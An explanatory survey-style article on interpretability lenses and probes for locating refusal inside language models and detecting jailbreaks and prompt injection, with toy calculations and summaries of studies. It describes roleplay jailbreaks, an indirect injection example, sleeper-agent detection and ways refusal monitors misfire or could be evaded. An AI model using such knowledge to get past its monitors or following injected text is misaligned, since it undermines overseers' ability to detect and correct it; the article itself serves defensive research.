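# Layerwise decoding for detecting refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

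## Reading a model's predictions at every layer

Layerwise decoding is a family of methods for reading a language model's next-word predictions before the model has finished computing them. A language model passes its input through a stack of processing stages called layers, often several dozen, and converts the result into a prediction only after the last one. Layerwise decoding also performs that conversion at earlier layers, which gives one prediction per layer. The methods belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They matter for AI safety because the processing that makes a chat model answer or refuse a harmful request, or follow an instruction that an attacker has slipped into a document, must happen somewhere in those layers.

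### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of between 50,000 and 250,000 entries. For every token in its input the model holds a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often a few thousand. The vector at one token position after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_\ell$. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that

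$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ adds and $L$ is the number of layers. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The additive form is also what makes layerwise decoding plausible in the first place: a hidden state halfway up the stack has the same length as the final one and already contains part of the same sum.

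After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state, a step called normalization, and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. The product is one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At the last token of a prompt, the model is therefore predicting how the reply begins, so this is a natural place to look for a refusal.

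### Refusal, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train chat models to turn down certain requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. For example, a library might train its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel, so that when a reader asks who the murderer is, it replies "I cannot tell you that." Refusals tend to start with a few stock words such as "I cannot" or "Sorry", and compliant replies tend to start with others such as "Sure", so the next-token prediction carries some information about whether the model will refuse. This information is imperfect because a reply that isn't a refusal can also start with "I cannot", as in "I cannot recommend this book enough."

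A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a reader might find a wording that gets the library's chatbot to name the murderer.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its assigned task. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page with a soup recipe, but the page also tells any AI system to write a poem about cheese, and the assistant writes the poem. This injection is indirect because the instruction came from a web page rather than the user. The poem is a problem only because the wrong party asked for it. The assistant wasn't trained to refuse such requests, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome. Searching for refusal words may not help in this case, and injection detectors have to look for something else.

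### The logit lens

A lens is any method that decodes an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, dates from 2020 and applies the model's own output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the equation for the residual stream by setting $F$, the contribution of each layer, to zero for every later layer. The lens therefore shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. It requires access to the model's weights but no training. Its predictions at successive layers for one input form a prediction trajectory. In GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the lens first worked, the trajectory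 converges fairly steadily on the final answer. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the general pattern is that early layers often yield superficial or apparently unrelated continuations and later ones settle on the answer.

An invented model with a three-token vocabulary, two numbers in each hidden state and no normalization is small enough to work through by hand. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Sure", (0, 1) for "cannot" and (0, 0) for "the". At a middle layer, the hidden state at the last position of some prompt is (0.5, 2.0). Its dot products with the unembedding vectors give logits of 0.5 for "Sure", 2.0 for "cannot" and 0 for "the". The exponentials of these logits are 1.65, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 10.04, so the probability of "cannot" is 7.39/10.04, or 74%. At the final layer, the hidden state at the same position is (3.0, 1.0). The exponentials are then 20.09, 2.72 and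 1.00, and the probability of "Sure" is 84%.

Two explanations fit these numbers. A refusal may have formed by the middle layer, and the later layers may then have removed it by adding (2.5, −1.0). Or the later layers of this model may always swap the two numbers and then add (1.0, 0.5), which also turns (0.5, 2.0) into (3.0, 1.0). In that case, a large second number at the middle layer meant "Sure" all along, and no refusal ever existed. The logit lens gives "cannot" 74% in both cases because it decodes the middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer.

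### Distortions of the logit lens, and the tuned lens

Real models do depart from that assumption. Belrose and colleagues measured by how much in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model. For each vocabulary token they averaged the probability that the logit lens assigned to it at a given layer over a large sample of text, did the same with the model's final output, and compared the two averages by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

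$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they part. An unbiased lens would score near zero: it could be wrong about individual sentences, but it would not favour some tokens across the board. The logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of two separate models of the Pythia family, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion, differed by 0.0068 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on a geometric average weighted by the final output, one sixteenth of their proper share.

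If the lens underestimates a token's probability at every middle layer, that probability will seem to rise towards the final layers for any input. A rise in the probability of "cannot" across layers on a harmful prompt is therefore weak evidence about the prompt on its own. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer is safer, because a constant bias affects both.

The lens fails more obviously in other models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. An alarming word could therefore appear as a "prediction" in the middle layers only because it was in the prompt.

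Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a correction before the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ makes up for what the later layers add on average. Together they form an affine map, one for each layer. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only these maps, so as to minimize the expected KL divergence from the model's final prediction:

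$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\big\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big].$$

A tuned lens estimates, from the hidden state at a given layer, what the model is most likely to end up predicting. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set, one lens per layer, in under an hour on one eight-GPU machine, and its predictions were much less biased than the logit lens's. They also applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA. On a set of helpful and harmless conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained directly on Vicuna. This is convenient for safety work, since refusal is largely a product of such further training.

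*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens at each layer of a twelve-layer model, using 204,800 tokens of text. After the seventh layer, the correct next token ranked first 10.8% of the time under the logit lens and 19.0% under the tuned lens. After the last layer, where there is nothing left to correct, both figures were 39.0%. Early readings can also differ from the model's final prediction. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer for about 47% of positions, so for roughly 8% it ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last.

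The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign of a significant effect on its results when it swapped one lens for the other on 100 held-out prompts, though this check was exploratory and used a single random seed. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) kept the logit lens but analyzed only the last ten layers, because readings from early layers can be poorly calibrated.

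The choices made in training a lens also affect its predictions. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) developed smaller tuned lenses for large models. A full matrix $A_\ell$ has $d^2$ entries, nearly 17 million per layer when $d$ is 4,096, and their version builds it from two much thinner matrices. On GPT-2 Small, the smaller lens and the full one had the same top token in 70% of cases, averaged over layers. Even a version with as many parameters as the full lens agreed with it in only 79% of cases, although the two came about equally close to the model's final distribution. The top token at a middle layer therefore depends partly on the lens. Probabilities summed over a group of refusal words, or differences between groups of prompts, should depend on it less.

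### The Jacobian lens

A tuned lens can miss intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the model's final answer as early as possible, whatever the model is computing at that layer. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the model presumably computes "heart" before "four", but the lens's training doesn't reward showing "heart". A tuned lens could similarly miss a refusal that forms at one layer and disappears by a later one.

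Gurnee and colleagues, in an Anthropic paper of July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed the Jacobian lens as an alternative. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how much the $i$-th number of the final hidden state changes when the $j$-th number of the middle one changes slightly. Attention carries a change at position $t$ to later positions as well, so the lens averages over prompts, over positions $t$ and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

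$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The reading now shows which tokens this hidden state tends to promote, at this position or later ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. They also note that the published code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them, and that the code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. Fitting takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per prompt, and the original work used about a thousand prompts. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

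In the invented model whose later layers swap the two numbers and add (1.0, 0.5), the three lenses read the same middle state, (0.5, 2.0), as follows.

| Lens | Vector it decodes | "Sure" | "cannot" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0.5, 2.0) | 16% | 74% | 10% |
| Jacobian lens | (2.0, 0.5) | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| Tuned lens | (3.0, 1.0) | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The Jacobian here is just the swap, because the added constant does not depend on the hidden state and drops out. A well-trained tuned lens learns both the swap and the constant, so it reproduces the final output exactly. If the later layers had only added (2.5, −1.0) without swapping the coordinates, the Jacobian would have been the identity, and the Jacobian lens would have agreed with the logit lens on "cannot". The Jacobian lens can therefore distinguish these two cases, for which the logit lens gives the same reading.

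That result depends on later layers treating every input alike. In a real model the Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the average Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual ones. On their analysis, the lens favours directions whose effect grows or persists through the layers, stays steady across token positions and is the same in different contexts. It may therefore miss a signal that comes and goes with context, which matters for attacks because they are unusual contexts. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens's readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readings were noisy, and later ones showed little more than the model's output. Like the other lenses, it decodes single tokens, so a concept that takes several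 tokens to spell may be hard to recognize.

### Lenses and probes

The older way to look for something in a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled hidden states to detect one property. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\mathrm{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{probe}}),$$

where $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. To build one for jailbreaks, a researcher collects prompts, marks each as jailbreak or not, records the hidden states and fits $W_{\mathrm{probe}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{probe}}$ to the marks. A lens needs no such labels. The logit lens involves no fitting at all. For the tuned lens the model's own final distribution is the target, and for the Jacobian lens the model's derivatives supply the matrix. As Pettyjohn and colleagues observe, one trained lens can then serve many analyses, whereas a probe tests one concept.

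A lens produces tens of thousands of probabilities per layer, but it doesn't classify the prompt. Researchers have to choose which tokens count as signs of refusal or, as Belrose and colleagues did in an early experiment on prompt injection, supply a set of normal prompts and check whether a new prompt's trajectory differs from theirs. They also have to set a threshold for raising the alarm, usually from labelled examples. A probe can use any pattern in the hidden state, including patterns that no vocabulary token expresses, but it may rely on something that merely accompanies the property in the training examples, such as their length or style. To check for part of this problem, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

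### Scoring a detector

Probes and lens-based monitors both give each input a score, with higher meaning more suspicious. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well these scores separate attacks from ordinary inputs. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, with ties counting half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three benign inputs score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the scores carry information but tend to rank attacks below benign inputs.

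The AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so it does not change with the threshold or with how rare attacks are, though both matter a good deal in practice. A monitor that flags 1% of benign inputs will raise 10,000 false alarms per million benign inputs, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many attacks they catch at that false positive rate.

A simple detector can achieve a high AUROC. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues collected two small sets of hidden states, one from prompts in which the assistant answered yes to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and one from prompts in which it answered no. They then subtracted one set's average from the other's to get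 a direction. Projecting new hidden states onto this direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the example prompts contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the hidden states being so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

### Readable signals and used signals

None of this shows that the model uses what a lens or probe detects. A hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a lens will still decode it. Conversely, *PatchLens* notes that information the model does use may never appear among the top tokens.

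The way to find out is to intervene. One can remove the component of a hidden state that lies along a direction $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

let the model continue from $\tilde{h}$ and see whether its output changes. A change shows that the removed component mattered, as long as the removal did not damage something else along with it. No change is harder to interpret, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

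Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Belrose and colleagues searched one layer of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the tuned lens, then replaced each direction's value in the model with its average. Directions with a large influence on the lens also had a large influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found none that strongly affected the lens but barely affected the model, which is decent evidence that this lens's readings were not artifacts of the lens itself.

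Pettyjohn and colleagues got a result less favorable to the lens when they studied toxic language in a model with eight billion parameters. They ranked six kinds of location inside the layers by how much toxicity the lens showed there, and then by how much the model's toxicity fell when they subtracted a toxic direction there. The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.43. The lens showed the least toxicity at the MLP outputs, where the intervention reduced the model's toxicity most. It showed a lot of toxicity at the MLP inputs, where the intervention made the model more toxic.

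A monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies attacks, even if the signal plays no causal role in the model's behaviour. The causal role starts to matter once someone tries to evade the monitor. If the misbehaviour depends on the signal, suppressing the signal should also prevent the misbehaviour. There is no such protection if the model never uses the signal.

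## Where refusal appears inside an aligned model

Researchers have placed the point at which a model "decides" to refuse anywhere from its first few layers to its last few. Much of the disagreement arises because "decides" can refer to three different events. The first is recognition, in which the model represents a request as one of the forbidden kind. For example, when a reader asks the library's chatbot who the murderer is, the hidden states may come to differ from those for a question about opening hours. The second is reaching the refusal state, a condition of the hidden states from which the model will go on to decline. The third is the appearance of refusal wording, when a lens at some layer ranks "cannot" or "Sorry" above every other token.

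Each of these can occur without the others, so they are usually measured in different ways. A chatbot with no refusal training could recognize a question about the ending and answer it anyway. A trained one could decline without using any refusal word, for example by saying "The last chapter is worth the wait".

| What appears | Usual measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests | Whether the model will refuse |
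| Refusal state | A direction that changes whether the model refuses when researchers add or remove it | Where the refusal begins |
| Refusal wording | The rank or probability of refusal words under a lens | Whether the model will refuse in other words, or later in its reply |

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the refusal state in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states just after the instruction, where the chat format places a few fixed tokens before the reply begins. For every layer $\ell$ and every one of these positions $i$, they subtracted the average harmless hidden state from the average harmful one:

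$$r_{\ell,i} = \mu^{\text{harmful}}_{\ell,i} - \mu^{\text{harmless}}_{\ell,i}.$$

A model with 32 layers and five such positions yields 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that did best on another set of prompts. Removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and the model's behaviour otherwise had to stay much the same. They found such a direction in all 13 models. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

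The subtraction compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so alone it would only measure recognition of harmful prompts. The behavioural tests connect the direction to refusal. They also select the layer whose direction steers the model best, which may not be the layer where a refusal starts.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also uses refusal words to choose among the candidates. It scores each one by comparing the probability that the reply starts with a refusal word, such as "Sorry", with the probability that it starts with any other token. Each language needs its own list of refusal words. The score would be of very little use for a model that opened every reply in the same way.

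### Harm and refusal at different positions

Harmful requests are usually also the ones a model refuses, so most experiments cannot distinguish recognition from the refusal state. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, got around this by studying a model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens of the chat format. At each position and layer they computed

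$$s_\ell(h) = \cos\big(h,\ \mu_\ell^{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h,\ \mu_\ell^{\text{accepted harmless}}\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, and each $\mu_\ell$ is the average hidden state of a group of requests that the model handled correctly. A positive score means that the hidden state lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

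At the end of the instruction, harmful requests tended to score positive and harmless ones negative, whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, the scores instead followed the model's behaviour. This held for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The scores at the end of the prompt began to follow behaviour in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Two probes at the same layer could therefore measure different things if they read different tokens.

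Zhao and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects. It is less clear that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse, because "No" is a typical refusal word and the direction may just promote such words.

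The fixed tokens at the end of the prompt contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%. The other two models still refused more than 80%, so refusal doesn't depend entirely on these tokens. According to *HARC* (2026), the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. A probe on the middle layers of that model may well pick up a mixture of harm and refusal.

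### Early classifiers and middle-layer words

In the influential paper *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that early layers recognize harm, middle layers turn this recognition into a leaning for or against the request, and later layers turn the leaning into the opening words of a reply.

To test whether models recognize harmful requests in their early layers, Zhou and colleagues trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network with 100 hidden units, on the hidden state at the last position of each layer. The models came from five families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from three published benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. The classifiers' accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and exceeded 95% a few layers later. Base models,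 which have had no training to refuse, gave about the same results as the chat models built from them. The researchers concluded that models learn the difference between harmful and harmless requests in pre-training, the initial phase in which they learn to predict text.

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that when they assigned the labels at random, accuracy was near chance for most models and below 68% for the rest, so the classifiers had not simply memorized the prompts. They also used the classifiers to distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude. Accuracy averaged about 95%, although the topics were very similar. Claude's prompts were somewhat longer, averaging 13.9 tokens against 9.8, but Zhou and colleagues could not say whether length explained the result. The harmful and harmless prompts in the main experiment also came from different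 sources, so the classifiers could have reached 95% without using harm at all. This applies equally to the base models and the chat models.

The conclusion about pre-training may still be right. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured separately how well a layer's updates distinguish harmful prompts and how strongly they write a refusal. It found that post-training mainly makes the updates write a refusal more strongly.

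Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the first layers gave meaningless tokens. Between layers 16 and 24, words such as "glad" and "pleasure" appeared for harmless requests, and words such as "sorry" and "illegal" appeared for harmful ones. Later layers replaced these with the standard openings of a reply. The middle layers of base models produced similar words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request.

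Zhou and colleagues called the middle-layer words emotion tokens, but their list of negative emotions includes "cannot", "refuse", "unable" and "sorry". They also explain that a positive or negative emotion only means that the token points towards compliance or rejection. They may therefore have observed refusal wording that is already present in the middle layers and changes form in later layers, rather than a separate emotional stage that comes before refusal.

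They also measured how uniform the middle-layer readings were. For $N$ prompts, let $T_\ell$ be the $k$ tokens that most often appear among the lens's top $k$ at layer $\ell$, and let $f_\ell(t)$ be the number of prompts for which token $t$ does so. The consistency of the layer is

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N},$$

which equals 1 if every prompt produces the same $k$ tokens. With $k = 5$ and harmful prompts, the average over eight middle layers ranged from 0.25 in Vicuna 7B to 0.81 in Llama 2 13B. Across seven chat models, its correlation with the success rate of jailbreaks was −0.81, so more consistent models were harder to jailbreak. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between Llama's own chat models and the rest. The three Llama models had the highest consistency, and jailbreaks succeeded on them less than 5% of the time. Among the four Vicuna and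 Mistral models, where success rates ran from 48% to 73%, higher consistency did not go with fewer successful jailbreaks.

On this account, a jailbreak leaves early recognition intact but disrupts its link to the words decoded from the middle layers. By the sixth layer, the small classifiers could sort prompts into jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests with at least 97% accuracy. But in the middle layers, the lens readings for jailbreaks were mixed or consisted of compliant openings such as "Sure". In models with stronger safety training, refusal words sometimes ranked highest again in later layers.

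Zhou and colleagues imitated the disturbance by replacing one hidden state in a later layer, taken from harmful prompts, with one from harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests that Vicuna 7B carried out rose from 11% to 79%. It rose from 0.2% to 24% in Llama 3 8B, and only from 0% to 2% in Llama 2 7B.

These experiments show that the later hidden state affects the reply, but they don't fully show that the model still recognizes harm during a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often look odd, so a classifier that assigns them a separate class may be detecting their form. Replacing the hidden state has a similar problem because it overwrites everything there, including any information about harm.

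### How early a probe can predict refusal

*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) controlled more carefully for differences in style. Collu, Conte and colleagues collected about 5,000 requests that a model should refuse and 5,000 that it should answer. They made the two sets more alike by having a language model write harmful requests in the style of harmless ones, and harmless requests in the style of harmful ones. They also kept similar prompts in the same split so that no test prompt was a near copy of a training prompt. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token after every layer of three models, including the moderation model Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B.

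Linear probes classified 88% to 89% of the test prompts correctly after the first layer. A single layer can do little more than pool the words of the prompt, so much of this early accuracy probably comes from vocabulary. Accuracy rose above 99% within the first half of each model and barely improved in later layers. The best linear probe in that half reached 99.3% at layer 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 99.2% at layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 99.5% at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen-3.6-27B.

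The layer at which refusal "becomes predictable" depends heavily on the accuracy one asks for. From the layer-by-layer results of Collu and colleagues, a linear probe first reaches three possible thresholds at these layers:

| Model | Number of layers | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 36 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 64 | 2 | 6 | 21 |

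Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network also moves the 99% mark in Qwen-3.6-27B from layer 21 to layer 13. The test set had about 1,500 prompts, so one or two of them can change whether a layer reaches that mark.

Despite the paper's title, these probes measure recognition of harm more directly than refusal. Collu and colleagues removed collected prompts that an aligned model did not refuse, but their labels come from the source datasets, not from how each of the three models responded to each prompt. They acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses. Showing that a probe predicts refusal would require testing it on cases where a model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one, such as the mistakes that Zhao and colleagues collected.

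*SafeDepth* (2026) gives an example of such disagreement in models that save computation by choosing, token by token, which layers to run. A linear probe at layer 16 identified harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946. In some cases, a single later choice about which layers to run reversed the outcome, even though the probe strongly identified the request as harmful either way.

### Why the "first" refusal layer moves

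Refusal can appear to arise much later in a model when judged by its wording than when judged by the refusal direction. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The word "sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, and it ranked first in all 17 cases by layer 23. For the same model, *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) found that the refusal direction from layer 14 worked best.

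Neither figure is the layer at which the model decides to refuse, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* warns that its readings do not locate a causal decision point. "Sorry" was the third token of these replies, so the model had already begun to refuse by the time the lens was used to look for it. Requiring the token to rank first in the whole vocabulary is also strict, and the logit lens can underestimate a token's probability in the middle layers. A more lenient threshold or a tuned lens might well have revealed signs of refusal earlier.

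*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used a tuned lens on Llama-3.1-8B to track the token "I", which opened most of that model's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. In open-ended replies, the signal rose gradually through the layers, so the layer at which refusal first appears depends on the threshold chosen. It also depends on the word tracked. In the same model, Yeo and colleagues found that the logit lens favoured "cannot" in earlier layers and "I" in later ones. A monitor that tracked only "I" would therefore detect refusal at a later layer than one that tracked "cannot", even though both words belong to the opening "I cannot".

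*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) examined which weights produce refusal by copying weights from aligned models into their base versions and measuring how much of the refusal behavior transferred. Most of it transferred with the MLP weights, particularly those of the middle layers. Developers can use this result to choose which parts of a model to protect during further training, but it doesn't show when a particular refusal becomes readable to a monitor.

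The different layers reported for refusal roughly fit an order in which the model recognizes a harmful request before it words the refusal. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examined one component of the refusal direction at several depths. The component was associated with content such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9, and with apologies and safety warnings at layer 31.

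### Refusing without the expected words

The model that Yeo and colleagues trained does not show this progression to refusal wording at the end of the prompt. To get models to work out what a user wants before answering, they trained Llama-3.1-8B for their main experiments on 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Each request was paired with a reply that first states the intention behind it, then answers or declines.

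Before this training, the logit lens clearly separated the two kinds of request. Harmful ones produced "cannot" and then "I", while harmless ones most often produced "Here". After the training, both produced "first", "the" and "to", as in "First, I need to". The trained model was nevertheless much better at refusing harmful requests. One automated jailbreak method succeeded on 88 of 100 requests with the original model and on 19 with the trained one.

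The lens correctly decoded the model's next words, which began a statement about the user's intention. The refusal came later in the reply, so it was wrong to assume that a coming refusal would show at the end of the prompt.

A monitor built on that assumption will miss every harmful request to this model if it relies on refusal words to detect harm. If it instead treats the absence of those words on a harmful request as a sign of a successful jailbreak, it will report a jailbreak when the model is about to refuse. A monitor calibrated on the original Llama-3.1-8B could also mistake the new words at the start of a refusal for compliance, because "The" and "To" were the most common openings of that model's non-refusing replies in the data behind *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*.

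Models trained to reason at length before they answer raise the same difficulty. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens to such a model and compared harmful requests that it eventually refused with ones that it carried out. In both groups, words such as "Okay" rose in rank towards the top in the deep layers, while "Sorry" and "I" dropped. Ordinary chat models can also decline without stock phrases. When *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* removed a component of the refusal direction at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, outright refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%. In another 15% of cases, the model changed the subject or reframed the request without saying it refused.

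A monitor could read the hidden states at the point where the model finishes reasoning or stating its intention. It would have to find that point in each reply, and the warning would come only after the model had written a good deal of text.

At the end of the prompt, looking for harm may work better than looking for refusal words. Yeo and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their trained model at layers 9 to 14 and found that harmful and harmless requests still formed separate groups. The refusal direction was weaker than in the original model, and removing it prevented far fewer refusals. A probe trained on labelled requests could probably still detect the harmful ones, but it would not show whether the model was going to refuse them. That may not be determined until the model has written out the user's intention.

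## What a jailbreak changes on the way to the output

If a model recognizes a harmful request before it words a refusal, a jailbreak might disrupt the refusal without affecting the recognition. Much of the work on internal monitors relies on this idea. The argument has three premises:

1. The model registers early on that a request is harmful.
2. A jailbreak leaves this registration largely intact.
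3. The jailbreak succeeds by weakening a later step, which would have turned the registration into a refusal.

A monitor of earlier layers could therefore detect harm that no longer shows in the output. For example, a reader asks the library's chatbot to play a retired detective who can't keep secrets, then asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot gives the name. On this argument, some of the chatbot's hidden states would still differ from those it has when a reader asks the same detective about opening hours.

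"Early" and "later" can refer to a layer's depth in the model, a token's position in the prompt, or the time at which the model writes a token of its reply. The model runs through all its layers for every token it writes, so something that happens late in a reply can still happen in an early layer. Evidence about position or time therefore doesn't by itself support a monitor of early layers.

The first premise is fairly well supported for plain requests, since probes can identify most of the harmful ones within the first half of a model's layers. The other two premises are harder to establish because they concern what happens under attack.

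### Harm signals at the request

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks that leave the harmful request in plain words but surround it with a persona, a scenario and instructions. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and put both into the same roleplay wrapper. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones. This gives a contrast $r$ without the wrapper and a contrast $\delta$ with it. They then measured how much of the original contrast remained:

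$$\rho = \frac{\delta^\top r}{\|r\|^2}.$$

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the original along the original direction, and a score of 0 means it has no component in that direction. For example, if $r$ is (4, 0) and $\delta$ is (1, 2), the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that when a wrapper turned refusals into compliance, the contrast stayed strong at the tokens of the request and weakened at the tokens that introduce the reply. This held across three model families and two sets of harmful requests. Wherever they could compare successful and failed jailbreaks, the remaining contrast at the start of the reply was weaker in the successful ones. This is good evidence for the second and third premises, because both sides of the subtraction had the same wrapper.

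However, part of this result follows necessarily from the models' architecture. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so instructions placed after a request cannot change the hidden states at the request. Only the parts of the wrapper before the request could have weakened the contrast there.

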